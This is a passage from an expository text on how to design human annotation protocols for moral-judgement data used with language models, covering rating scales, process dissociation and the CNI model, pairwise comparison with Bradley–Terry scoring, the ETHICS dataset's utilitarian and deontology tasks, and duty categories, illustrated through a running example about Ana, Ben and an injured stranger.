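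How researchers classify ratings at the midpoint of a scale can change their results considerably. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* had language models rate the acceptability of behaviour in everyday dilemmas from 0 to 1, then split the ratings at 0.5 into acceptable and immoral. The researchers first counted ratings of exactly 0.5 as immoral. On deontology, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then scored 56 out of 100 for how well its labels matched the models' collective verdict. When the researchers counted the 0.5 ratings as acceptable instead, its score rose to 78, although its ratings were the same. They took the jump as a sign that the model often gave neutral ratings.

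Using a scale with an even number of points, and so no midpoint, doesn't solve the problem, because an annotator who can't tell must then lean one way, and her guess looks the same as someone else's mild opinion. A better design keeps the midpoint, gives it one meaning, such as "the reasons on each side are equally strong", and adds a separate answer for "the story doesn't give enough information".

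### Good but not required

The upper end of a single scale also doesn't show whether a good act is required. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond what duty requires. In the first experiment by Murray and colleagues, the generous choices included offering a kidney to a cousin and giving up a raffle prize for hurricane relief. Participants thought these choices very good but not obligatory, rating them on average about 86 on a slider from bad to good and about 23 on a slider from optional to obligatory.

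Offering a kidney and returning a lost wallet might both get a 7 on a single scale from wrong to right. Keeping both kidneys isn't forbidden, though most people would say that keeping the wallet is. The rating of an act therefore doesn't show what the annotator would think of someone who failed to do it. Two annotators could each give Ana a 7 for staying with the stranger, one because she thinks Ana had to stay and the other because she thinks Ana was generous. They would disagree sharply about Ana if she had driven past to pick up Ben instead.

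A single scale can order acts by how admirable they are, but an act's place in that order doesn't show whether it is required. If a researcher reserves the top of the scale for acts beyond duty and puts required acts lower down, paying for one's groceries will sit near the middle, since it is required but hardly admirable. Having a cup of tea will sit there too, although skipping it makes no moral difference. The researcher therefore has to ask separately whether an act is required.

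Even a separate question about permissibility can be hard to interpret if participants answer on a slider. Participants rated the generous choices almost 20 points more permissible than the selfish ones, although on average they placed both on the permissible side. If permission is all or nothing, one permitted act can't be more permitted than another. The difference may reflect greater confidence or just approval, which is what Malle suspected such scales measure. This is another reason to offer categories instead of a slider for questions about duties.

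### One score for two sensitivities

Psychologists often use sacrificial dilemmas to measure how utilitarian or deontological people are. They count how often a participant finds the harmful act unacceptable and interpret a high rate as deontological and a low rate as utilitarian. But a participant can get the same score whether she rejects the act because she feels strongly about the rule against harming or because she isn't very moved by the number of people it would save.

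Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, separated the two inclinations with process dissociation, a method that uses pairs of dilemmas. In the standard version of each dilemma, the harm does more good than bad, so utilitarianism and deontology conflict. In the other version, the harm brings no net benefit, so it is unacceptable under both theories. In the method's model, a person's utilitarian inclination settles a share U of her answers. When it doesn't settle an answer, her deontological inclination does so with probability D, and when neither does, she finds the harm acceptable.

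When the harm brings no net benefit, she should reject it at a rate of U + (1 − U) × D, since either inclination leads her to reject it. When the harm brings a net benefit, her utilitarian inclination leads her to accept it, so she should reject it at a rate of (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second rate by (1 − U) gives D.

Suppose Carla and Dev both reject the harm in 60 per cent of the standard dilemmas, but differ when the harm brings no net benefit.

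| | Rejects harm without net benefit | Rejects harm with net benefit | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86 |
| Dev | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.67 |

Carla and Dev score as equally deontological on the standard dilemmas alone. When the other dilemmas are included, Carla appears more sensitive than Dev to both the benefits and the rule, but these two differences cancel out in the usual score.

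Conway and Gawronski tested whether U and D could change independently. Giving people a simultaneous mental task lowered U without changing D, while encouraging empathy raised D without changing U. On the standard dilemmas alone, both changes should make people reject the harm more often, so a researcher with only that score could not tell the effect of distraction from that of empathy. Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015), in *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, later applied the method to data from 40 studies to compare women and men on each inclination.

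Process dissociation describes annotators rather than cases, so it can't be applied to a single rating of Ana. Each annotator would need to judge many pairs of stories, such as one in which Ana breaks her promise in order to help an injured stranger and one in which she breaks it to chat with a healthy one.

### Adding a preference for doing nothing

In the standard dilemmas, the utilitarian answer always involves doing something and the deontological answer always involves holding back, so anyone who simply dislikes intervening will look like a deontologist. The CNI model, which stands for consequences, norms and inaction, is an attempt to measure this dislike of intervening as well. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) explain and defend the model in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*.

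The model requires four versions of each dilemma. In two versions of one dilemma, a surgeon can kill a patient to use his organs for others, which a norm forbids. In the other two, the surgeon can stop a colleague from doing this, which a norm requires. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. A program uses how often people choose to act in each of the four versions to estimate C for sensitivity to consequences, N for sensitivity to norms and I for the preference for inaction, where an I of 0.5 means no preference.

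To see how this works, suppose that C is 0.20, N is 0.30 and I is 0.50. Consequences settle 20 per cent of the answers. Norms settle 30 per cent of the remaining 80, which makes 24 per cent. In the 56 per cent that are left, the person acts half the time, adding 28 per cent to the rate of acting in every version. The predicted rates are then:

| | Benefits greater than costs | Benefits smaller than costs |
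|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | 20 + 28 = 48% | 28% |
| A norm requires acting | 20 + 24 + 28 = 72% | 24 + 28 = 52% |

One study that Gawronski and colleagues review shows that the standard dilemmas can mislead when used alone. Participants who scored high on a measure of psychopathy had a sensitivity to consequences (C) of 0.13 and a sensitivity to norms (N) of 0.00, while low scorers had a C of 0.27 and an N of 0.36. The preference for inaction was 0.53 among high scorers and 0.59 among low scorers. From these figures, the model predicts that 54 per cent of high scorers and 46 per cent of low scorers will accept the sacrifice in the standard dilemma. The usual score would count the high scorers as more utilitarian, even though they were only about half as sensitive to consequences and accepted the sacrifice more often because the norm against it had no measurable effect on them.

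The wording of the question also affected these numbers. Two studies compared asking for a moral judgement with asking what participants would do themselves. The preference for inaction rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in one study and from 0.44 to 0.58 in the other, while sensitivity to consequences did not change significantly. So an annotator who says she wouldn't have stayed with the stranger isn't necessarily saying that Ana was wrong to stay.

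### Whether the numbers mean what they seem to

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, raise several objections to the CNI model, some of which also apply to process dissociation. They argue that a preference for inaction is part of deontological judgement rather than a separate influence that contaminates it, because "first, do no harm" is itself a deontological rule and favours doing nothing. They also doubt that the surgeon stories are a fair comparison, because the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm that requires someone to stop a colleague from killing one. Swapping them therefore changes the norm's strength as well as its direction.

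Baron and Goodwin's most serious objection concerns the cases where norms and consequences favour the same option. In one of the original studies, about 30 per cent of answers in these cases went against both. Baron and Goodwin suspected that participants had read the stories differently from the researchers. They gave 100 people two of the original dilemmas, along with some new ones, and also asked which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. Between 26 and 40 per cent of answers to the original dilemmas went against both norms and consequences as the researchers classified them, but only 4 to 9 per cent did as the participants classified them. Some participants thought of options that the story didn't mention, such as quarantining an infectious student.

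The lower figures may be slight underestimates because, as Baron and Goodwin acknowledge, people sometimes adjust their view of the facts to fit a choice they have already made. But the difference is large, and it affects the example of Carla and Dev. Dev accepted harm in 30 per cent of the cases where it supposedly brought no net benefit. If he noticed a benefit that the researcher overlooked, he was paying close attention to consequences, and his U of 0.10 is too low.

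Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not what they consciously think. People can act in line with a norm without having it in mind. The model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. They accept that a preference for inaction can be deontological and that some of their labels were misleading. They also withdrew one of their six basic dilemmas, about paying a ransom for a journalist, because the norm had no effect on answers in six of eight studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Without that dilemma, 23 of 24 comparisons between groups came out the same as before.

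Baron and Goodwin (2021) answered in a second article, also called *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. They accept that the model fits well, but point out that it can still give the wrong values for what it is meant to measure. They describe a choice between a cheap cancer test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, and a better test for a random half of the patients, which would save 1,100. Equal treatment favours the cheap test, while consequences favour the better one. Suppose that people split evenly between the two, and that everyone chooses the cheap test when it would also save more lives. The model then gives a C of 0.5 and an N of 1, although people followed each consideration equally often, and it can't estimate I.

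The same thing happens in process dissociation. If the stories are so clear that everyone rejects harm without a net benefit, the rejection rate for that harm is 1, and U is 1 minus the rejection rate for beneficial harm. D is the rejection rate for beneficial harm divided by (1 − U), which now equals that same rate, so D is 1 for anybody who ever rejects beneficial harm. The method yields two informative numbers only if people sometimes accept harm that seems pointless, and their reasons for doing so matter a great deal.

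Baron and Goodwin seem to be right about this, at least for exact values. That doesn't justify using a single score, which mixes the same influences without showing that it does. Their questionnaire may be the most useful part of the dispute for annotation. They asked separately what the person should do, which outcome was better and whether a rule favoured one option. A researcher can ask an annotator all three questions about one story without using a model or assuming that the annotator shares the researcher's reading of the story.

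### Two theories on one six-point scale

In 2025, *Probabilistic Aggregation* asked annotators a deontological and a utilitarian question about each narrator in a set of Reddit dilemmas, both answered on the same scale from 1 ("totally immoral") to 6 ("totally moral"). The deontological question asked whether the behaviour was required, permitted or forbidden, but the scale offered none of those answers. An annotator who thought the behaviour was merely permitted had to convert that judgement into a degree of morality. The utilitarian question asked whether the behaviour brought the greatest total benefit to the greatest number of people. An annotator who thought it did a lot of good, but less than another option would have done, also had to decide how moral that made it.

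The researchers then counted ratings from 1 to 3 as immoral and from 4 to 6 as acceptable. This puts "slightly moral" in the same category as "totally moral" and in the opposite category from "slightly immoral". The results suggest that grouping the ratings this way discarded useful information. Across 400 rated samples, the human labels matched the language models' collective verdict 56 per cent of the time for deontology and 61 per cent for utilitarianism, where chance would give 50. Among samples that people had rated totally moral or totally immoral, agreement was 68 and 78 per cent.

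The study also reports group verdicts from ten Asian and ten European annotators on ten dilemmas. Each group gave each dilemma one label for deontology and one for utilitarianism, and the two labels match in 18 of the 20 pairs. Both exceptions concern a woman who found out that her boyfriend was seeing her twin sister and, in anger, told him about the sister's genetic disease. The theories may agree about most quarrels on Reddit, or annotators who saw the same answer options under both questions may have given their general opinion of the narrator twice. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because no answer on the scale belonged to only one of the theories. The researchers describe the study as preliminary and call for a more robust human annotation protocol.

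### When one scale is enough

A single scale works well when the researcher wants to measure one thing that comes in degrees and the question names it. "How bad was it for Ben that Ana didn't come?" and "How much blame does Ana deserve?" are both reasonable questions for a seven-point scale. The answers won't show whether Ana had a duty to stay, but that isn't what the researcher is trying to measure.

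A single scale is also a quick way to sort cases. If nearly everyone rates an act at the same end of the scale, it probably isn't controversial, and the researcher can save her longer list of questions for cases where ratings are spread out or bunched in the middle. She should look at the distribution of ratings, not just the average, because ten ratings of 4 have the same average as five 1s and five 7s.

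Single scales work best in experiments. Cushman used only single scales, and he learned a lot because he changed one fact at a time and kept the question fixed within each group. A researcher could ask 100 people how wrong it was of Ana to let Ben down, and ask another 100 about a version in which the company has already offered Ben a second date. If the average falls from 4.5 to 3, and people were assigned to the groups at random, the researcher can conclude that the second date made a difference without knowing what anyone meant by a 4.

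## Labelling utilitarian scenarios by comparing outcomes

To label utilitarian scenarios, a researcher can describe two outcomes and ask the annotator which is better, instead of asking for a rating on a scale from wrong to right. Researchers call this format pairwise comparison.

### Why an ordering suits this framework

Hendrycks and colleagues based the utilitarian task in ETHICS on comparisons partly because a coarse scale cannot separate similar outcomes. Suppose Ben reaches his interview on time in two versions of a story, but gets soaked on the way in one of them. An annotator might rate both versions 6 out of 7, even though she has no doubt that the version where he stays dry is better.

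The other reason is that utility, the quantity a utilitarian wants to maximise, has no natural zero or unit. Scores of 2, 5 and 11 for three outcomes carry the same information as 104, 110 and 122, which come from doubling each score and adding 100. The order stays the same, and the second gap is still twice the first. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way. No single number is correct, so two annotators who agree about everything could still give different ratings.

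Ranking two outcomes doesn't show how good either one is. In one ETHICS pair, the "more pleasant" scenario is learning on your birthday that you have cancer, because the alternative is learning it on your wedding day.

The comparison also has to be between outcomes, and many moral surveys compare something else. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question about which of two patients should get a kidney. Both would gain 25 years of life, but the first has waited five years and the second has waited one. Someone who picks the first patient because of the longer wait is thinking about fairness, so their answer doesn't show which outcome they think is better.

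Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that such questions confuse means with ends. They asked people to compare the overall results of a heart-transplant system, including deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, and used a program to find the policy that best achieves the preferred results. They also included equity, which a classic utilitarian would not value for its own sake. The equivalent for Ana is to ask which afternoon went better for everyone, not what she should have done.

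### How ETHICS collects and uses its rankings

The workers who wrote the ETHICS scenarios first had to pass a test. They then wrote similarly worded first-person scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would find them. In one published pair, the narrator goes on a first date, and their mother insists on text messages in one scenario and on coming along in the other. "Pleasant" meant more than physical comfort, and examples in the instructions included solving a problem, finishing a novel and helping a friend. Workers had to avoid giveaways such as $10 in one scenario and $100 in the other.

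Other workers, who saw the scenarios in random order, then ranked them again. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a set only if a majority of seven workers agreed with the original ranking. The finished task has about 23,000 pairs.

A language model learns from these pairs to compute a function U, which takes a single scenario and returns a number. For a pair in which people ranked s1 above s2, the training program computes a penalty, or loss:

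loss = −log σ(U(s1) − U(s2)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the model gives both scenarios the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if s1 scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which raises the scores of preferred scenarios and lowers the others. Training uses no target scores for individual scenarios. To test the model, the researchers use it to score new scenarios one by one and check whether the scores follow the same order as the human ranking.

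### From votes to distances

The Bradley–Terry model is based on the same formula. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) describes the model as the most common way to turn comparisons into scores. It gives each outcome a score U and predicts that the share of people who prefer A to B is σ(U(A) − U(B)). Researchers usually estimate the scores from the votes. If a share p prefers A, then U(A) − U(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

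Suppose 100 annotators compare three ways Ana's afternoon could have gone:

- A: she stays until the ambulance comes, and Ben misses the interview.
- B: she stays for ten minutes and then leaves, and Ben arrives late.
- C: she drives on, and Ben arrives on time.

If 75 per cent prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 75 per cent also prefer B to C, that gap is 1.10 too. The gap between A and C should then be 2.20, which means odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90 per cent will prefer A to C.

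Now suppose that only 60 per cent do. With 100 annotators, chance is very unlikely to produce a shortfall of 30 points. Nor does anyone have to be confused, because these four groups would produce exactly those votes:

| Annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 15 | B | C | A |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 10 | C | B | A |

The 15 people who put the compromise last may think that Ben loses the job if he is late, so Ana might as well stay. Each person's ranking is consistent, but they aren't all ordering the outcomes along the same line. If the researcher fits the model to the three results anyway, it predicts about 62, 62 and 73 per cent, all of which are wrong. She would do better to find out what divides the groups. She can discover the problem only if she asks people to compare A and C directly instead of inferring the answer.

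Even when the model fits, the gap between two scores measures how consistently people choose one outcome over the other, which can differ from how much better that outcome is. If 99 of 100 annotators prefer finding $11 to finding $10, the gap is about 4.6, more than four times the gap between A and B, even though the extra dollar hardly matters. The scores are often called utilities, but they can describe people who aren't utilitarians. As Keswani and colleagues point out, the same method works for someone who chooses between patients based on their past misbehaviour.

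Health researchers have a way to supply the missing zero and unit. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* explains that, for the Global Burden of Disease project, people in several countries read about two individuals and said which was healthier. The researchers converted the answers into weights from 0, for perfect health, to 1, for a state equivalent to death. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) included "full health" and "being dead" among the states people compared, so the comparisons fixed both ends of the scale. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, also started from paired comparisons, by 3,994 respondents, and the mildest condition received a weight of 0.007. Moral researchers could likewise include an uneventful afternoon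 and a permanent injury among the outcomes they ask people to compare. That would make the scores easier to interpret, though they would still depend on how often people agree.

### One person's pleasure and everyone's welfare

The ETHICS rankings cover only one person's pleasure, as an item in the writers' test makes explicit. In it, a mother checks on her teenage son, who needs better grades, and finds him studying, cramming or playing a video game. The instructions are to rank the versions by how pleasant they are for the mother, not the son, although a utilitarian would count both.

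A separate ranking for each person wouldn't supply the missing information. Ben is better off if Ana drives and the stranger is better off if she stays, so their rankings conflict, and neither shows who has more at stake. To add up welfare, a researcher needs to measure each gain and loss in a common unit. If she doubles only Ben's numbers, his loss may then outweigh the stranger's gain, although nothing about the afternoon has changed.

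In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) come closer to measuring the welfare of several people. They asked 301 people about cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, for reasons ranging from a dropped spoon to a diabetic's urgent need for sugar. Participants rated, from −50 to +50, how much worse or better off the cutter and the first, middle and last person in line would be. They also rated the combined effect on everyone in line and said whether cutting was acceptable.

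A protocol for Ana would need to change two of the questions Awad and colleagues used. They asked how likely the scenario was to happen on a given day, but a utilitarian needs to know how likely each effect is once Ana has chosen. Their final question asked for a verdict on acceptability, which people don't judge by welfare alone. The rating most strongly related to that verdict was how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in line.

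### A fuller protocol for Ana and Ben

The annotator starts by listing everyone whom Ana's choice affects. For each person, she writes down what changes if Ana stays instead of driving, how large the gain or loss would be from −50 to +50, and how likely it is. The instructions tell her that 10 points must mean the same amount of welfare for everybody. One annotator's answers might look like this:

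| Person | Effect of Ana's staying | Size | Chance | Size × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Has company and first aid | +20 | 90% | +18 |
| Stranger | Avoids a lasting injury | +50 | 10% | +5 |
| Ben | Loses a job he would have got | −40 | 30% | −12 |
| Ben | Is upset at missing the interview | −10 | 100% | −10 |
| Ana | Has to face an angry friend | −5 | 80% | −4 |

The total is −3, slightly in favour of driving. But the list leaves out another applicant, who gets the job if Ben would otherwise have got it. Suppose that person needs it a little less than Ben does, so the gain is 30 points with the same 30 per cent chance. This adds 9, which brings the total to +6, in favour of staying. Few annotators would think of the other applicant unprompted, so the researcher should ask whether anyone else gains or loses before asking for numbers.

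The annotator then answers the main question: taking everyone together, which outcome is better, or are they equally good? The researcher should record this answer separately from the total and not replace it with the total, because verdicts that a program computes from people's answers can differ from the ones they give directly. When the two conflict, the researcher can show the annotator the table and ask which part the annotator would change. The table also helps explain disagreement between annotators. If one gives Ben a 30 per cent chance of getting the job and another gives him 80 per cent, they disagree about the facts, and adding a sentence about Ben's qualifications might settle it.

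Asking for welfare estimates first could influence the verdict. Awad and colleagues asked the welfare questions first for half of their participants and the verdict first for the others, and found no significant difference in any of 25 scenarios. This suggests that the order matters little, but it is not conclusive because each test compared groups of only about 50 people on a low-stakes question.

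Annotators may also disagree on the estimates, which is a more serious worry. In *Farsight* (2024), three raters judged the likelihood and severity of each of 895 harms that AI applications might cause. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. In *SciHazard* (2026), by contrast, experts who judged the danger of scientific answers agreed much more closely on two separate components, how workable the information was and how much risk it added (alpha of 0.81 and 0.77), than on a single score for overall harm (0.57).

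Definitions and effort may explain the difference. The *Farsight* raters rated how far they agreed that a harm "is severe", without a definition of severe, while the *SciHazard* experts had well-defined components and spent almost an hour and a half on each item. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it suggests giving annotators examples along the scale, such as −5 for missing a bus and −40 for losing a badly needed job.

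A language model could draft the table to save time. For *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), models listed the people a response might affect, the harms and benefits to each, and how likely, severe and immediate these were. Human annotators then checked whether each entry was plausible or reasonable. However, an annotator checking entry by entry may not notice that the other applicant is missing from the list.

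### Numbers, ties and circular answers

A utilitarian has to care about how many people are affected and by how much. Hendrycks and colleagues' RoBERTa-large model learned a utility function, U, that handled quantities inconsistently. Winning $100,000 scored 15.2, but winning $101,000 scored only 14.9, and everyone on Earth dying scored higher than getting into a severe car accident. Saving 1,000 lives scored 8.8, and saving a million scored 9.3.

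That last result is more reasonable than it looks, because the function estimates how pleasant a scenario is for the narrator, and somebody who saves a million lives is presumably not a thousand times happier than somebody who saves a thousand. The money example is a mistake on any interpretation. But these results come from an early language model, and ETHICS offers little evidence on whether its annotators were also insensitive to numbers, since the writers avoided pairs that differed only in quantity.

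A researcher can check whether annotators account for the number of people affected by asking some of them about one injured stranger and others about three. If the two groups' ratings barely differ, she should ask for the effect on one person and multiply it by the number of people herself.

Annotators need a separate answer option for ties. Kinnear and colleagues note that most studies force a choice. If 100 annotators all think Ana's two options are equally good and pick at random, about 50 will choose each, and the result will look the same as strong disagreement. For a utilitarian, a tie means that either act is right. Zilberstein and colleagues let participants call two outcomes equal and, when answers are noisy, interpret this as a difference too small for the person to judge reliably. "I can't tell from the story" should be a separate option, as on a rating scale.

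Annotators' preferences may also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this. When a single annotator's preferences form a cycle, she may have made a mistake, the outcomes may be nearly equal, or she may have thought about Ben in one comparison and the stranger in the next. Asking her to rank all three outcomes at once will often resolve the cycle.

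A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator's ranking is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the outcomes A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three outcomes the same score, as if nobody had a preference. Asking these annotators again won't remove the cycle, because they haven't made a mistake.

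### Choosing which pairs to ask about

For Ana's case alone, one comparison per annotator may be enough. Putting many outcomes on one scale can take far more, because n outcomes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 45 pairs for 10 outcomes, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000, and each additional annotator repeats the whole set. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) recommends comparing every pair if the budget is unlimited, but adds that most of the comparisons hardly improve the scores.

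The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to use a random selection of pairs. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten times as many comparisons as items is usually enough for acceptable reliability. For 100 outcomes, that means 1,000 comparisons in total instead of 4,950 per annotator. About three-quarters of the datasets came from education, where assessors mostly compare students' work, so researchers should plan for more comparisons if their annotators disagree more about moral judgements than teachers do about essays.

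Another remedy is best-worst scaling. The annotator sees four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z, and picks the best and the worst. If she picks W as best and Z as worst, she has ranked W above the other three, and X and Y above Z. Her two choices therefore rank every pair except X and Y, or five of the six. An outcome's score is the percentage of times people chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

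*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split the answers into random halves and measured the correlation between the two resulting rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling needed 30 per cent as many annotations to reach 0.95. The gap was widest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

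These figures count a set of four as one annotation, although it takes two answers and more reading. The extra effort is small when the items are single words, but four stories as long as Ana's would take several minutes, and annotators might forget the first by the time they reached the fourth. Best-worst scaling therefore suits outcomes that fit in a sentence, such as "Ben misses the interview".

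A program can also choose each pair based on the annotator's earlier answers, to avoid asking about preferences it can already predict. Zilberstein and colleagues needed only about 40 questions per participant this way. Their method assumes that a person's preferences follow a weighted sum of the different results. That assumption seems to have worked for heart transplants, where language models that also had participants' written explanations predicted their choices no better than this method did.

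Some annotators may have moral preferences that no weighted sum captures, such as the rule "if a life is in danger, nothing else matters, and otherwise I weigh things up". Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose preferences changed during the survey, were noisy, or had a different form from the one the program assumed. When these problems were severe, choosing pairs adaptively did no better than choosing them at random, and sometimes did worse, but it still helped when the problems were mild.

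Adaptive selection also tends to inflate scale separation reliability, the statistic most researchers use to check such scores. In Kinnear and colleagues' data, this statistic averaged 0.92 in adaptive studies and 0.85 in non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of comparisons per item. Random pairs are the safer default until researchers know how stable their annotators' answers are.

### Comparisons against ratings

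The best recent test of ratings against pairwise comparisons comes from art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. Each expert rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 and also compared the paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones), was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of category and aesthetic quality.

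Comparisons still did better when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. Quantity could have explained part of the advantage, since each painting got one rating per expert on each quality but appeared in about 24 comparisons. Ratings were still useful because comparisons can rank paintings without showing whether any of them is good. The researchers therefore fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these ratings, two methods of scoring the comparisons gave results 0.16 points apart on average, against 0.28 without them.

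In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people who judged how well captions fitted pictures were also faster and more consistent when making comparisons. The study was small, and in many pairs the two items differed widely in quality, which makes agreement easy. The format can also change the answers. In 58 per cent of 500 comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the scores people gave to two chatbot responses side by side were inconsistent with the scores given to the same responses one at a time.

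None of these studies asked about moral outcomes, which, unlike paintings and captions, put several people's interests at stake. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* warns that a comparison forces people to combine several dimensions into a single choice. In Ana's case, the annotator has to weigh a stranger's pain against Ben's job in one click. If the annotator has already estimated the size and chance of each effect, the researcher can at least see what went into the choice.

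## Labelling deontological scenarios by duty, permission and excuse

A table of gains and losses leaves out Ana's promise to Ben. Deontologists care about that promise and ask whether Ana was allowed to stay, a question whose answer is a category.

### Required, optional, forbidden

An act is forbidden if not doing it is required, and permitted if not doing it isn't required. It is optional if neither doing it nor leaving it undone is required. In the traditional scheme set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), every act is therefore exactly one of required, optional or forbidden. In the encyclopedia's example, you have to return a friend's car by noon. Keeping it past noon is forbidden, returning it with a full battery is optional, and buying your friend dinner goes beyond your duty.

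"Permitted" overlaps with "required", since people are allowed to do their duty. If the answer options are "required", "permitted" and "forbidden", an annotator who thinks Ana had to stay can truthfully tick "permitted". Changing that option to "permitted but not required" removes the overlap.

The three categories do not distinguish good acts that go beyond duty from other permitted acts. The philosopher J. O. Urmson raised this objection in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002). One of his examples was a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. A protocol can keep the three categories and ask anyone who answers "permitted but not required" whether the act was morally good, bad or neither. This question also identifies permitted but inconsiderate acts, such as the plane passenger's refusal to swap seats.

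Turning the categories into points on a scale loses information. If a researcher codes forbidden as 1, optional as 2 and required as 3, five "required" answers and five "forbidden" ones average 2, or "optional", an answer none of the annotators gave.

A scale also loses the logical link between an act and its alternative, so it can't be used for the consistency check that duty labels allow. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 30 say staying was required, 50 say it was optional and 20 say it was forbidden. If staying and driving on were Ana's only options, a similar group judging driving on should give roughly the reverse, with 20 answering "required", 50 "optional" and 30 "forbidden". If 60 of them answer "forbidden" instead, some annotators are probably using the word to express mild disapproval.

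The check assumes that duties never truly conflict, which some philosophers deny. An annotator might think that Ana would have done wrong whatever she chose, and therefore answer "forbidden" both times. The researcher should ask about such answers before treating them as mistakes.

### Duties that give way

Ross compared conflicting moral claims to physical forces. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but the body's movement depends on all the forces acting on it. In the same way, staying tends to be wrong because it breaks Ana's promise and right because it relieves distress. An annotator who follows Ross therefore has to judge whether the promise created a duty and whether anything overrode that duty.

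Ross held that promises create moral claims as self-evidently as two and two make four, but that nobody can be certain which claim is weightier in a particular case. He compared weighing claims to judging a poem as a whole, since there is no rule for adding up its beauties and faults. His comparison with arithmetic is debatable, but it suggests that annotators should agree more about whether a duty exists than about whether it outweighs other duties. If they disagree a lot about whether Ana had any duty to Ben, the researcher should check the wording of the story.

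The kind of duty matters too. Ross's list covers keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, justice, doing good, self-improvement and not injuring others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he generally gave the first three more weight than doing good. The stranger's claim on Ana therefore generally carries less weight than a promise, because it is only a claim to be helped. If Ana's own careless driving had injured him, she would have a duty to repair a wrong, which Ross ranked alongside keeping promises.

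A promise still matters morally when a stronger duty overrides it. Ross wrote that someone who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, though not shame, and has a duty to make it up to the other person. Ana may therefore owe Ben something even if she was right to stay, and an annotator who labels only the status of her act cannot record that remaining duty.

### Requests and roles in ETHICS

The deontology task in ETHICS has about 25,000 examples in two parts, which correspond roughly to Ross's two judgements. The roles part labels whether a duty exists. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers name a role and write reasonable and unreasonable responsibilities for it. For a high-school teacher, a reasonable responsibility might be to give students feedback, and an unreasonable one might be to cook them dinner or let them cheat.

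For the requests part, one character asks for something and another offers an excuse. The published example is "Could you walk my dog now?", with three replies:

- The neighbours don't walk their dog.
- The dog is sick.
- The dog was walked 30 minutes ago.

The neighbours' habits are irrelevant. The other replies are better because they suggest that a walk would do the dog harm or little good. None of the three mentions a competing duty, as "I have to take my son to hospital" would.

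The label "unreasonable" doesn't distinguish weak excuses from irrelevant ones. "My programme is about to start" is relevant, since the person asked might miss the programme, but it is probably too weak if the dog badly needs to go out. An annotator would give it the same label as the reply about the neighbours, which is irrelevant. Machidon and colleagues had annotators classify excuses further, with "irrelevant" and "impossible to fulfil" among the options. Pairs of annotators chose the same class 63 per cent of the time.

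The label also doesn't show whether the annotator thought the request created a duty. If a near-stranger asks you to walk his dog, you may owe him only a polite reply, and almost any excuse will do. Ana's promise gives Ben a much clearer claim.

The Japanese dataset *JETHICS* has the same two parts, roles and requests. Agreement (kappa) among the workers who checked the labels was 0.78 for roles and 0.61 for requests. Ross's view would predict this difference, but the role scenarios may simply be easier, such as one about whether an exam invigilator should sing during the exam.

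### Changing one word

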